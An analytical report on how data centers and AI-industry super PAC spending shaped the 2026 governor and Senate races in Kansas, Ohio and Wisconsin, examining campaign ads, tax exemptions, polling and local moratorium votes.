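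The network made a similar choice in Florida. Leading the Future pledged $5 million to support Byron Donalds, the candidate in NPR's Florida example, for governor. Donalds had also announced a federal bill to regulate data centers. The network accepted candidates who promised to control costs, and it may have thought they needed such promises to win. Holscher's moratorium was a much clearer threat to construction.

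The main conflict was over taxes. An ad could truthfully promise that Masterson would make data centers pay for their electricity without mentioning that he was defending a 20-year sales tax exemption. A voter who heard only "pay their own way" might reasonably have expected him to end the exemption.

### The campaign's own spending in Kansas

No record has turned up of how much Build American AI spent in Kansas or of any specific ad it ran there. On 26 October, eight days before the election, a person familiar with the spending told NBC News that the group's new super PAC, Building the Future, was spending more than $1.5 million to support Masterson. *Data Center PAC Spends EPIC Cash In Kansas Elections* (2026), a post on the local blog Tony's Kansas City, quotes the report. The amount comes from that unnamed person, and confirming it would require state campaign finance records.

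Build American AI said in August that it was focusing on issues "for now". Its super PAC entered the Kansas governor's race within eight weeks.

By 11 October, Holscher was already criticizing about $1 million in technology industry support for Masterson. Most of that was probably Leading the Future's $800,000, since Building the Future's spending became public two weeks later. She also attacked Masterson for dining with and taking donations from a trade association that represents Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. The money helped Masterson pay for ads but also helped Holscher argue that he worked for wealthy donors.

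The AI network was still a fairly small part of the Republican effort. *It's official* (Hanna, 2026) cites AdImpact's figure of $19 million for the Republican Governors Association's television and digital ads, about eight times what the two AI super PACs reportedly spent. Overall, Republicans outspent Democrats by more than three to one.

| Spender | Purpose | Date in 2026 | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
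| Kansas Comeback | Against Masterson in the primary | From around the start of July | About $360,000 on broadcast television | Sunflower State Journal |
| Leading the Future | For Masterson | By 16 August | $800,000 | Jenkins |
| Build American AI | For data centers | Announced 31 August | No Kansas figure found | Axios |
| Building the Future | For Masterson | Reported 26 October | More than $1.5 million | Tony's Kansas City |
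| Republican Governors Association | Against Holscher | Not given | $19 million on television and digital ads | Hanna |

### The result

The Associated Press declared Holscher the winner on 12 November, nine days after the election. She led 50.3% to 49.7% at that point, according to Inquisitr's *Cindy Holscher defeats Ty Masterson for Kansas governor, AP projects* (2026). The race was so close that election workers in all 105 counties hand-counted ballots from randomly chosen precincts to check the results.

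For 60 years, whenever a Kansas governor had retired or reached the term limit, the other party had won the next election. That pattern favored Masterson, a Republican, because the outgoing governor, Laura Kelly, was a Democrat. Before the vote, observers considered the Kansas governorship the most likely to pass from Democrats to Republicans.

Data centers could have made the difference in Holscher's upset win. About 4,000 people switching from Holscher to Masterson would have reversed the result, so any issue that moved a few thousand votes could also have been decisive, including property taxes, Masterson's main theme. Gibbs found no direct evidence that data centers drove Holscher's win, though one resident told a Kansas City television station in August that they "may as well be the defining moment of the November election".

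Democrats also won other statewide races in Kansas. Chris Mann defeated the Republican attorney general, Kris Kobach, and Adam Hamilton defeated Senator Roger Marshall, the party's first Senate win in the state since 1932. Holscher and Hamilton both relied on Johnson County, the populous suburbs of Kansas City, where Holscher won more than 60% of the vote. The county had been moving toward Democrats since 2016, long before data centers became an issue.

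Data centers were also an issue in Marshall's race. On 30 September, he voted to advance a Republican bill on electricity rates for large customers, but it fell three votes short of the 60 it needed, according to AP's *Despite Moran, Marshall's vote Data Center Bill falls short in Senate* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* that Tomorrow Together, a Democratic super PAC that favors AI regulation, ran ads against Marshall in a purchase that also covered Ohio.

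A national poll quoted in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) found that more than half of midterm voters considered AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote, but it does not show how the issue affected Kansas. *In Kansas, a data center backlash is uniting voters* (Gardenswartz, 2026) reported that even some Trump supporters in the state were turning against the president over health, utility costs and farmland, though the report's summary does not give a number.

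Local ballots are better evidence of what voters thought about data centers because they covered only that issue. Americus, El Dorado, Emporia and Ottawa all voted for some form of temporary ban, so Build American AI's side lost all four votes in one of the first states it had chosen. The four cities aren't representative of the whole state, and places with an active local dispute were more likely to hold a vote.

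### What could happen in 2027

Holscher will need Republican votes to pass a moratorium. Republicans kept majorities in both chambers but lost the supermajority that had let them override vetoes, according to Kansas News Service's *Democrat Cindy Holscher is the next Kansas governor* (2026). Masterson is still the top Republican in the Senate. Holscher can probably block new incentives she dislikes, but repealing existing ones would take an agreement with the legislature.

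*Kansas livestock producers, Leavenworth County join movement to restrict data center development* (Kaminski, 2026) reported that by 4 December no one had proposed statewide rules for the coming session. Electricity costs look like the easiest subject for a compromise, since both nominees promised to protect other customers. The Kansas Livestock Association, which has about 5,600 members, has said it would support laws to protect neighboring landowners and make developers restore the land when a data center closes. Its members are divided because some hope to sell land to developers.

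Counties are setting their own rules for data centers without waiting for the state. On 2 December, Leavenworth County adopted noise limits, a new zoning district, extra requirements for power plants and a rule requiring the removal of above-ground equipment when a data center closes. The rules do not apply retroactively to Project Bluestem, though its developer can choose to follow them. The project's zoning hearing was due the following week.

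## Ohio: a Senate race fought over data centers

Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won Ohio's Senate race after a summer of ads that tied the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, to data centers. By August, the two candidates wanted similar rules for the industry and argued mainly about who was to blame for the data centers Ohio already had. Build American AI had named Ohio as one of its first three states, but no record has turned up that it or Building the Future spent money on the Senate race.

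Brown was a senator from 2007 to 2025 and lost his seat in a race in which the crypto super PAC Fairshake opposed him. Husted was lieutenant governor from 2019 until January 2025, when Governor Mike DeWine, a fellow Republican, appointed him to the seat JD Vance left to become vice president. The 2026 election was for the last two years of Vance's term.

### The boom and the tax break

Ohio has more than 200 data centers, the fifth most of any state, according to figures from the state's consumer advocate cited in ABC News' *Backlash to data centers could cost GOP a Senate seat in Ohio* (2026). Much of the dispute over them concerns a sales-tax exemption for their equipment. Sivaraman's *Ohio U.S. Senate candidates offer contrasting visions for data centers* reports that the legislature passed the exemption with little public notice in 2011, when very large facilities were still rare.

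The exemption cost far more than the state expected. Officials had forecast a loss of $135.8 million, according to a statement on the Ohio Senate website. In 2025, it cost nearly $1.6 billion in state sales tax and $446 million in local sales tax, Signal Akron reported. In the summer of 2025, Republican legislators voted to end the exemption, but DeWine vetoed the measure. In May 2026, after the state's tax department revealed the cost, DeWine froze new exemptions.

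The freeze did not affect deals already signed. Amazon will keep the exemption until at least 2055, Meta until at least 2056 and Google until at least 2058, on any data center they build in Ohio, according to state contracts cited in *Data center action is one question facing Ohio lawmakers* (Donaldson, 2026).

The largest project is in Piketon, a village in southern Ohio. OpenAI confirmed in August that it was behind the plan to build a data center there on federal land with the developer SB Energy, the chipmaker Nvidia and the US Department of Energy. Sivaraman says the project would be 10 gigawatts and run on a new $33.3 billion natural gas plant. The Times Leader's *Data centers front and center in Ohio Senate race* (2026) puts its demand at 8 gigawatts, about the output of eight large power plants. Both figures exceed the 6.8 gigawatts by which PJM, the regional grid, missed its supply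 target in its latest auction, so a project this size could hardly rely on the existing grid.

The Times Leader also reports that the project could bring 35,000 jobs through 2032 and $120 million in community investment. Most of the jobs are probably in construction, since Ohio's data centers together had about 17,300 permanent operating jobs in 2024, by an industry-friendly estimate.

### Brown's ads and the $2.5 billion

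*‘Pitchfork Populism’ Over Data Centers Rattles Ohio’s U.S. Senate Race* (Gearino, 2026) reports that the candidates paid almost no attention to data centers in 2025. In late June 2026, Brown told Spectrum News that Ohio should end its tax breaks for data centers. The first television ad followed in the second week of July, according to *Data centers heat up Ohio Senate race* (Cama, 2026). It called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and did not mention what Brown would do instead. *Sherrod Brown aims to court anti-data center voters* (Parks, 2026) reports that Brown released two more ads on 20 July. One of the three July ads promised to make data centers pay the full cost of their electricity. Another line, quoted by the Cincinnati television station WCPO, accused Husted of "force-feeding" Ohio "massive energy-sucking facilities".

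Brown's side also accused Husted of "giving corporations over $2.5 billion in out of control tax breaks", in the wording MPR News published. That number matches an estimate in a study for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, a business group that defends the tax breaks. Signal Ohio, a news site, explains that the total covers 2017 to 2024 and combines three things:

- the state sales-tax exemption
- state tax credits for creating jobs
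- property-tax abatements from local governments, which usually cancel 75% of a data center's tax for 15 to 30 years

The $2.5 billion figure is a real estimate from a source with no reason to inflate it, but saying that Husted gave the money away is a stretch. The estimate starts two years before he became lieutenant governor, and towns and counties decided whether to grant some of the money. A lieutenant governor does not vote on tax laws or sign them, and the state made its first long deals with the largest companies under DeWine's predecessor, John Kasich.

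In another way the figure is too low, because it leaves out 2025, when the sales-tax exemption alone cost the state and local governments about $2 billion. The true cost up to 2024 may be higher as well, since the Chamber's study came out before the tax department disclosed how badly its forecast had missed. The study also estimated that data centers paid $5.2 billion in taxes over the same eight years.

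The same ad blamed Husted for electric bills rising "by thousands of dollars", a claim that is harder to defend. The fact-checking site PolitiFact checked a related claim by Brown about House Bill 6, a 2019 energy law at the center of a corruption scandal. Husted had supported the law. PolitiFact found that residential electricity costs had risen by $702.36 between the law's passage and June 2026. Experts told PolitiFact that the law contributed to the rise, but that the main factors were natural gas prices, the growth of data centers and the regional power auctions. If the $702 is the rise in a yearly bill, a household could have paid thousands of dollars more over several years. Data centers would account for only part of that increase, and Husted's work to attract them would account for even less.

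Brown exaggerated the number of data centers too. In an August interview with the Statehouse News Bureau, he called Husted the "point man for these 230 or 240 new data centers" (Donaldson, 2026, *Ohio's U.S. Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers*). Ohio had a little over 200 in total, and some of them opened before Husted took office.

### What Husted had done, and whether the position changed

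Husted was still one of the industry's main promoters in Ohio. A month after he became lieutenant governor, Google announced a $600 million data center in New Albany, near Columbus, with a reported $43.5 million sales-tax break over 15 years. Husted called the investment "great news for our state". He similarly praised a $7.8 billion Amazon investment in 2023 and another $2.3 billion from Google in 2024. Sivaraman found that Husted had backed tens of millions of dollars in tax breaks for individual projects. As late as 22 July 2026, two weeks into Brown's ad campaign, Husted said on a conservative podcast that "when we look in the mirror, we are the problem", because everyone who goes online uses data centers.

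In the same month, Husted introduced the Ratepayer Protection Act in the Senate, one day after Brown released an ad on the subject. The bill would require state utility regulators to consider rules that charge the largest power users for the costs they cause, but regulators could reject those rules. Energy experts told Sivaraman that Congress has little power over household bills because state commissions and regional grid operators hold most of it. A House version passed its committee unanimously in July, so the idea was not Husted's alone and the one-day gap may be a coincidence.

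When Spectrum News asked Husted about a change of position, he answered, "It's not really a shift." He said he had always held the companies accountable by making them pay local property taxes and pushing them to hire locally.

This defense is strongest on electricity. Husted had joined Trump at the White House in March, when technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. In early June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Husted wanted data centers to offset the power they used. Both came before Brown's first ad. (Husted's campaign later described the March event as an executive order "requiring" companies to fund their own power, but the pledge they signed is voluntary.)

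The property-tax argument is weaker, because local governments usually waived three-quarters of that tax. Husted once backed the sales-tax exemption but said in late July that the state should no longer award it, about a month after Brown had said the same. Husted also told Donaldson that the companies had "earned that backlash" by explaining their benefits badly.

### Brown's record by the same standard

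Brown had also changed position. In 2010, as a first-term senator, he secured $2.8 million for a research center near Dayton to develop water cooling for large data centers. In 2015, he issued a press release welcoming Amazon's cloud business to central Ohio. Sivaraman found no other public statement by Brown on data centers in more than three decades in Congress. Brown did not object while Ohio was signing the tax deals that the 2026 ads attacked. A Republican guest on a program from the Columbus public broadcaster WOSU (2026) complained that Brown had "never opposed data centers" until about three months before an election.

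The complaint is partly fair, but Brown praised one project and paid for some research, while Husted spent six years recruiting the industry as part of his job. Brown's attacks on data centers also put him at odds with construction unions, which support them. A union leader in central Ohio estimated in May that data centers made up at least 40% of members' working hours. The Ohio Building and Construction Trades Council had endorsed Brown in March, while Cleveland's building trades council endorsed Husted. David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Signal Ohio that Brown had made a rare break with organized labor and "reached a point where he's trying to win this election".

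| Question | Husted in summer 2026 | Brown in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Should Ohio award new sales-tax exemptions? | No, after backing them earlier | No |
| Should data centers pay for their own electricity? | Yes | Yes |
| Who should approve a project? | Local governments and residents | Local communities, with more openness |
| Should there be a moratorium? | Did not call for one | Did not call for one |

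Neither major-party candidate supported stopping construction, although 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban in a Bowling Green State University poll. Austin Baurichter, a volunteer for the anti-data center group Conserve Ohio, told Sivaraman that sensible opponents would pick whichever candidate they considered less bad. Baurichter did not seem to expect much to change as a result.

### The Republican committee's memo

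On 18 August, the National Republican Senatorial Committee addressed a memo titled "Ohio Data Center Risk" to AI companies operating in the state. The committee called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" and ranked them above every other issue in the race. It said Brown attacked data centers "because it works". It also said politicians could not repair the industry's "toxic brand" on their own, and that the companies would have to explain "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should want one". The committee warned that if Husted lost and data centers got the blame, politicians across the country would avoid the next project. Axios reported on the memo the next day.

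Signal Ohio's *Data centers are animating Ohio politics* (2026) interpreted the memo as a call for the technology industry to start contributing money, which seems right. The memo is therefore not neutral evidence about the race. The committee was asking some of the world's richest companies for help, and would get more if they felt responsible for the problem. Blaming data centers also let the committee avoid blaming its candidate or an unpopular president.

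Polls from the time do not clearly support the committee's account. The committee called the race a "dead heat" based on its own private polling, but Signal Ohio noted that two recent Fox News polls had Brown eight points ahead. Fox News' *Ohio Senate and Governor* (2026) surveyed 1,015 registered voters between 28 May and 1 June, more than a month before the first data center ad. If it was one of those two polls, Brown's lead was as large before the ads as after them, so something other than the ads must have produced it.

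Build American AI announced its campaign 13 days after the date on the memo. The campaign was much like what the committee had asked for, using industry money to explain, in Ohio and elsewhere, how data centers help communities and who should pay for them. But there are good reasons to doubt that the memo led to the campaign. Build American AI had been defending data centers on X since at least May. The Axios article that revealed the memo also reported that technology companies were already scrambling to put together media campaigns. And a warning about Ohio would not explain why the group also chose Kansas and Wisconsin. The memo may have hurried the announcement or moved Ohio up the list, or it may have had no effect, with the committee and Build American AI both responding to the same bad polls.

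### October: a rally, and ads from the other side

Husted was not running ads about data centers when NPR examined the race at the end of the summer. Trump, by contrast, said on the day the memo became public that a mayor or governor should "absolutely want" a data center, and that places that refused would be left behind. AP's *Trump defends data centers in Ohio* (2026) reports that he defended data centers again at a rally for Husted on 3 October.

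That put Husted in an awkward position, because his campaign had been saying that each community should decide for itself and that some had legitimate concerns, while Trump, who had come to help him, was treating refusing data centers as a mistake. Trump had carried Ohio by 11.2 points in 2024 and could still bring out Republican voters. But in *Ohio General Election 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,090 likely voters from 26 to 29 October, 54% disapproved of Trump's performance, nearly all of them strongly. The rally could have helped or hurt Husted, and the polls cannot separate its effect from everything else that happened that month.

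On 23 October, Gold reported that Tomorrow Together, the Democratic super PAC that favors AI regulation, was putting a combined $2.5 million into ads against Husted and Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas. The group's funders remain unconfirmed, though its FEC filings would show who they are. Its support for AI regulation is not enough to connect it to Anthropic or to Public First Action, which has its own super PACs.

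Other industries with an interest in data centers also helped Husted. Chevron, which produces natural gas, gave $200,000 in June to a super PAC supporting him, and a super PAC that promotes nuclear energy spent almost $75,000 on ads for him in the second quarter. Neither payment was necessarily about data centers, since Husted had long supported both natural gas and nuclear energy.

### What Build American AI's network did in Ohio

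Neither Axios nor Moore gave a figure for Ohio when reporting the campaign's launch, and none has appeared since. The only evidence that Build American AI advertised in the state is Ecarma's description of ads aimed at Ohio. By 1 December, Building the Future had reported federal spending only in South Carolina, so it had reported none for Husted or against Brown.

The network's absence from the race is surprising, because Brown was the best-known victim of the strategy it had copied from the crypto industry, was running again in one of its chosen states, and was campaigning against the data centers it was defending. It probably stayed out because its help would have hurt Husted. Brown asked in his ads who Husted was "really working for", and a few million dollars from AI investors would have let him say it was them. In Kansas, Cindy Holscher was using the network's spending to attack Ty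 Masterson in the same way. This is only a guess at the group's reasons, however, and issue ads that named neither candidate could have been meant to help Husted without appearing in federal records.

### The governor's race went further

Unlike the Senate candidates, both major-party candidates for governor wanted to stop new data centers under some conditions. Amy Acton, the Democrat, announced a "conditional moratorium" in July that would let developers build only if they covered all their utility costs, used union labor and met standards on openness and the environment, among other requirements.

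Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican, repeatedly called the data center boom "a good thing" in 2025, but in August 2026 he called for a halt to new projects until lawmakers required data centers to provide free electricity to people living nearby. He said in a statement quoted in OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) that Ohioans complained to him about data centers more than about anything except property taxes. Acton's campaign said voters could not trust him on the issue. Don Kissick, the Libertarian, also wanted a moratorium.

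The two plans differed mainly in what would end the halt. Ramaswamy wanted free power for neighbors of data centers, while Acton had a longer list of conditions that included building on former industrial sites rather than farmland. Either plan would have slowed construction much more than the policies Build American AI recommended. ACT Ohio, the political organization of the state's building trades, had endorsed Ramaswamy over Acton before he announced his plan.

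Acton won, and will succeed DeWine in January 2027.

### The results, and how much data centers mattered

CNN projected Brown's victory just after 11 p.m. on election night. With 88% of the vote counted, Brown led Husted 48.5% to 46.6% (Stevenson, 2026, *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*). The late October survey had shown nearly the same margin, with Brown ahead 50% to 48%.

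In a race that close, data centers could have decided the result by moving one voter in fifty. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters nationally called them a major factor in their vote, though not the most important one. Large majorities in every Senate battleground opposed having a data center built in their community. Most opponents voted for Democrats, so the issue seems to have helped Brown's party, though many of them would presumably have voted that way anyway. Most Republicans were also opposed, but they still voted mainly for Republicans.

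People who followed the race closely offered other explanations. Niven told Newsweek before the election that the biggest factor was that "Trump's popularity has plummeted". Zuckerman and Tobias (2026), in *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio’s 2026 U.S. Senate election*, credited Brown's focus on affordability. Affordability and data centers may be impossible to separate as issues, because the ads were largely about electric bills.

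Much of the shift toward Democrats in Ohio was probably national, since they took Republican Senate seats in several states that night, including South Carolina and Texas. Within Ohio, the late October survey had Acton leading Ramaswamy by six points and Brown leading Husted by two, even though Ramaswamy had called for a halt and Husted had not. If data centers had been the main thing hurting Republicans, Husted would more likely have been the one further behind. This is weak evidence against the committee's claim that data centers mattered more than anything else in the race, because the candidates differed in many other ways.

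The local ballot results are much clearer. Ohioans approved all 21 questions that restricted or banned data centers. Some coverage reports 18 of 18, probably because it counts communities rather than questions. In some places, 70% to 80% of voters supported the restrictions, according to The Highland County Press' *Will Ohio lawmakers pass data center legislation during lame duck?* The state already had 125 local moratoriums before the vote, according to Rogelberg (2026), *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*. As in Kansas, communities with an active dispute were more likely to hold a vote, but if the campaign was changing minds in Ohio, we might expect it to have won at least one of the 21.

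### What the legislature could do in 2027

Acton will need the legislature for much of the conditional moratorium, and legislators have already failed to agree on a smaller step, House Bill 646. The bill would have created a separate electricity rate for data centers, regulated their water use and capped local tax abatements at 50%. It also would have halved new sales-tax exemptions and let public records requests override the nondisclosure agreements that developers use to keep projects secret.

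The bill collapsed in June. House Speaker Matt Huffman, a Republican, said Senate leaders pulled the vote because House Republicans wanted to eliminate the exemption rather than reduce it. After the election, Huffman still called it "a good bill", and the Senate's president, Rob McColley, said everything was open for discussion again.

Senate Bill 374, sponsored by Republican Bill Blessing and Democrat Kent Smith, is simpler. It would end new exemptions on 1 October 2027. The bill had its first committee hearing in mid-November. If neither bill passes before the session closes at the end of December, sponsors will have to reintroduce them in 2027. Smith has also called for taking back benefits already awarded. That would be far harder because Amazon, Meta and Google have contracts, but without it the state will keep losing tax revenue from the three companies for about 30 years.

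Blessing expects reform eventually but told Donaldson that the alliance of business and labor behind data centers was "very formidable". This alliance has more influence over the legislature than it had over local voters. Build American AI has said it will expand its campaign as states draft their 2027 bills. Conserve Ohio is trying to bypass the legislature by collecting signatures to put a moratorium on the statewide ballot in 2027. Baurichter estimates that about 65% of the group's members are conservatives or voted for Trump in 2024.

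## Wisconsin: both candidates for governor ran against data centers

Tom Tiffany and David Crowley, the Republican and Democratic nominees for governor of Wisconsin, spent August accusing each other of being too friendly to data centers. Neither wanted to halt construction, and both had already accepted most of the conditions Build American AI was proposing. Crowley won on 3 November. In polls, opposition to data centers among Wisconsin voters was 78% in mid-August, before the group announced its campaign, and 74% in mid-September, afterward. The drop is small enough to be due to chance.

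### Port Washington and what a governor controls

OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the developer Vantage plan to build a data center campus worth more than $15 billion in Port Washington, a small city on Lake Michigan north of Milwaukee. The plan appears to have grown since October 2025, when the Washington Examiner's *Wisconsin voters believe data center costs not worth the benefit* (2025) described an $8 billion Vantage project, apparently the same one, and a proposal to give it $450 million in local property tax breaks. That is more than twice the abatement in Liberty, Missouri, though for a much larger project.

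The proposed tax breaks had helped make data centers a "hot-button issue" across the state. Supporters of construction talked mainly about jobs. Emily Pritzkow, head of the Wisconsin Building Trades Council, wrote in December 2025 that data centers created opportunities for thousands of people in the state. "This is the work that builds the middle class," she wrote (quoted in van Wagtendonk, 2026, *Amid Data Center Attack Ads, Crowley Balances Union Support, Public Opinion*).

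Other towns had similar disputes. Microsoft dropped one Wisconsin project in 2025 after local opposition, and several communities passed their own moratoriums, according to WRN's *Marquette poll shows increased opposition to AI data centers*. In Wisconsin Rapids, residents packed a planning commission meeting on 10 August, and nobody spoke in favor of the proposed data center. *Wisconsin Voters Hate Data Centers, But May Not Affect Election* (Martinez, 2026) describes MAGA shirts and rainbow pins in the same crowd. Kaitlyn Federwitz, who co-founded the local opposition group, asked for a moratorium to give the city time to write "the strongest ordinance that Wisconsin has seen".

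Those residents were talking to the right officials, because local governments decide zoning in Wisconsin, as they do in Kansas. Wisconsin's governor proposes the state budget and, with the state Senate's consent, appoints the members of the Public Service Commission, which approves electricity rates. The governor also has a say in the state's tax break for data centers, which a Republican legislature passed and the outgoing Democratic governor, Tony Evers, signed. So a candidate for governor could reasonably promise to change who pays for data centers, but would have much less power in office over whether a particular one was built.

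### Tiffany's attack and Crowley's reply

Crowley won the Democratic primary on 11 August. The next day, Tiffany, a member of Congress from northern Wisconsin, told reporters that Crowley would give "a blank check to data centers". By 18 August, Tiffany was running television ads that called his opponent "Data Center David Crowley" (Calvi, 2026, *Wisconsin governor race*). The text includes "Our lakes run dry. Family farms paved over," and ends with "Big Tech wins. Wisconsin pays." (Spears, 2026, *Data Centers a Hot Issue As Governor’s Race Takes Off*).

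The ad makes two checkable claims about Crowley. The first, that he "won't roll back tax incentives", is mostly fair. In July, Crowley told the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel that the state should not "automatically roll back" all of them, though he wanted a more rigorous review of whether taxpayers were getting enough in return.

The other claim, that "the people building them" funded his campaign, is misleading. The phrase refers to construction unions. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers and the Wisconsin Pipe Trades Association gave Crowley $86,000 each, and carpenters, steamfitters and operating engineers also made five-figure donations. These unions' members build data centers, but a viewer who heard "Big Tech wins" a moment later would probably have pictured technology companies.

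Tiffany received $5,000 from a donor closer to the industry, Robert Marchant, the lobbyist for the Wisconsin Data Center Coalition. The coalition had lobbied for sales tax exemptions and against a bill to ban secrecy agreements between data center companies and local governments. The donation is very small compared with the $26 million Tiffany raised between 1 July and 23 September, mostly from three billionaires, so it does not show that the industry backed his campaign either.

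Both men had spoken more favorably of data centers a few months earlier. At a forum in November 2025, Crowley said Wisconsin had the "opportunity" to become an "AI and data hub" for the whole world, and Tiffany's campaign circulated the video. In January, Tiffany called data centers "exciting new technology". He had also voted in Congress for the bill containing the ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Crowley's campaign pointed to a tax break for data center builders that Tiffany had supported. Both provisions were part of Trump's 2025 budget package, which covered so much else that Tiffany's vote for it is weak evidence of his views on either.

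Crowley answered the ads with videos about local control. In one, he said that if a community doesn't want a data center, "they shouldn't be forced to have one". Believe in Wisconsin PAC, an outside group supporting him, spent $634,795 in August on an ad promising that Crowley would "stop AI data centers from making your energy bills skyrocket", according to the NPR analysis published by MPR News. The ad listed this after lower costs and affordable housing, presenting data centers as another household expense. Energy bills were a safer subject for Crowley than tax breaks, on which Tiffany had taken the tougher position.

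### What the candidates proposed

Spears found that the nominees wanted several of the same rules. The table compares their positions with any that Build American AI had stated.

| Question | Tiffany | Crowley | Build American AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity costs | Protect customers' rates | Data centers pay the full cost of the power and infrastructure they need | Companies should pay for what they consume |
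| State tax break | Repeal it | Review it, without automatic repeal | No clear position |
| Secrecy agreements with local governments | Ban them | Ban them | No known proposal |
| Local consent | Communities have the final say | Communities have the final say | Communities should have a choice |
| Land, water and energy | Protect farmland | Protect natural resources; companies bring their own clean energy | A general promise to protect the environment |
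| Construction workers | No known requirement | Union labor only | A promise of jobs |
| Moratorium | No | No | No |

Crowley had the more detailed plan. He also wanted data centers to contribute to Focus on Energy, a state program that pays for energy efficiency and renewable power, and to cover the public services they require. He nicknamed his clean energy proposal the "Beyonce" plan, after the initials of "bring your own clean energy". It could have eased the strain on the grid as well as helping the climate. Spears describes Crowley as "encouraging" companies to bring their own clean energy, but van Wagtendonk describes a requirement to use renewable energy.

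The candidates talked about water less than the ads implied. Tiffany warned of lakes running dry but put more emphasis on protecting farmland, and Crowley promised in general terms to protect natural resources.

### Why neither wanted a moratorium

The Marquette Law School Poll's *Marquette Law Poll finds Crowley leading Tiffany among likely voters* (2026) reports that 67% of registered voters in mid-August favored banning data center construction for at least a year, including 83% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 53% of Republicans. Neither nominee supported such a moratorium, which put both at odds with most voters, including majorities of their own parties. Tiffany's campaign nonetheless released a clip of Crowley telling NBC that he did not support one.

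Francesca Hong, a state representative and democratic socialist from Madison, was the only Democrat in the primary who did. She wanted a one-year halt to new AI data centers and made the issue central to her campaign. She led a July Marquette Law School poll with 26%, while 45% were undecided. Crowley was not in that poll because he had dropped out on 8 July. He reentered the race on 18 July, after the candidate he had endorsed withdrew over errors in her campaign finance reports, and this time he had Evers's endorsement. He beat Hong by 3,673 votes (Ross, 2026, *Crowley beats Tiffany to become first Black governor in Wisconsin history*).

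Hong's defeat is poor evidence that Democrats rejected a moratorium. Crowley won by less than half a percentage point, with the governor's support and a surge of late money. In the poll taken just after the primary, more than four in five Democrats favored a ban. Voters also viewed Hong unfavorably, by 53% to 26%, for reasons that may have had little to do with data centers.

Crowley argued that a moratorium would do nothing about the data centers Wisconsin already had, while his rules would cover existing and future ones. This is true, but it is a weak reason to reject a moratorium, since a state can pause new projects and regulate existing ones at the same time. Federwitz wanted her city to use a pause to write better rules.

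The interests of the building trades are a more convincing explanation. A one-year ban would have taken work from their members, and Crowley had made union support central to his campaign. He is the son of a union electrician and mentioned his labor endorsements on the day he rejoined the race. His demand that only union workers build data centers would have done little for the trades during a ban.

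It's harder to show that the unions changed Crowley's mind. He was already enthusiastic about data centers at the forum in November 2025, and unions tend to endorse candidates who agree with them. His campaign said unions backed him because he would set "incredibly strict guardrails". Anne Lofaso, a labor law expert at the University of Cincinnati, told van Wagtendonk that legislation gives unions a floor from which to bargain, so strict rules and more construction could both suit them.

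Unions were also divided. Lofaso said many outside construction were skeptical because they expected AI to automate their members' jobs. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, had passed a resolution calling on technology companies to pay the energy and water costs of their data centers. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown attacked data centers at the risk of upsetting the building trades. Crowley took a position the trades could support, and it seems to have lost him few votes on the left. In the August poll, 98% of Democrats with a favorable view of Hong planned to vote for Crowley and none for Tiffany, although they were less enthusiastic about voting than those who liked Crowley.

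### What this meant for Build American AI

Before Build American AI announced its campaign on 31 August, Wisconsin's primary voters had eliminated the candidate for governor who posed the biggest threat to data center construction. Both remaining candidates, Crowley and Tiffany, agreed with the group that data centers should not raise other people's bills and that communities should have a choice. An ad making those points in September would have repeated what both candidates were telling voters.

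The candidates went further than the group in how they would apply those principles. Both wanted to ban secrecy agreements and let communities refuse a project, and the group had not committed to either measure. Tiffany's plan to repeal the state tax break and Crowley's demand for union labor and clean energy would both have raised the cost of building data centers in Wisconsin.

Unlike in Kansas, the network had no obvious favorite. Crowley was the safer choice for a developer who wanted to keep the tax break. Tiffany had voted for the ban on state AI laws, which was closer to Leading the Future's main goal, but his television ads used data centers as an insult.

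It is unclear whether the network took a side. Ecarma describes Build American AI ads aimed at Wisconsin but doesn't say how much they cost, and any money Building the Future spent on the governor's race would appear in state rather than federal records.

Build American AI's ads competed for attention with campaign spending on the governor's race, which Ross put at a record $195 million. If the group had spent $5 million in Wisconsin alone, a generous guess for a campaign of "millions" across three states, that would have equaled less than 3% of the total.

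### Whether opinion moved

The Marquette Law School Poll, a long-running survey of Wisconsin voters, has asked since October 2025 whether the benefits of data centers outweigh the costs or the reverse. These are the percentages who thought the costs were greater:

| Survey | All registered voters | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–22 October 2025 | 55% | 53% | 55% | 56% |
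| 11–19 February 2026 | 70% | 55% | 76% | 85% |
| 11–18 March 2026 | 69% | 62% | 69% | 77% |
| 8–16 July 2026 | 76% | 67% | 71% | 88% |
| 12–20 August 2026 | 78% | 64% | 80% | 94% |
| 16–23 September 2026 | 74% | 57% | 83% | 90% |

The figures through August come from the Marquette Law School Poll, and the last row comes from Martinez. Martinez does not date the survey, but the article appeared on 20 October, before the next poll came out, so it must refer to the September poll. Spears gives 73% for July, but the pollster reported 76%.

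The largest change came well before the campaign, between October and February. Some of it may be due to the wording, because the October question mentioned that Microsoft had abandoned a project after local opposition and the later ones did not. In October 2025, the poll's director, Charles Franklin, said there was "no difference by party", but by August, Democrats were 30 points more likely than Republicans to say the costs were greater.

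Opposition fell by 4 points between Marquette's August and September polls, the two that matter for the campaign. Marquette interviewed 891 registered voters in August, with a margin of error of 4 points. The September poll had 843 respondents and a margin of 4.3 points, according to Kremer (2026), in *Crowley Holds Slim Edge Over Tiffany In New Marquette Poll*.

Both surveys have sampling error, so the margin of error for the change between them is larger than for either one. Combining the two margins (the square root of 4² + 4.3²) gives about 5.9 points. Published margins assume an even split of opinion, and the error is somewhat smaller when three-quarters of people agree, so a better estimate is about 5 points. The real change could have been anywhere from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 1, which is consistent with either a modest shift toward data centers or no shift.

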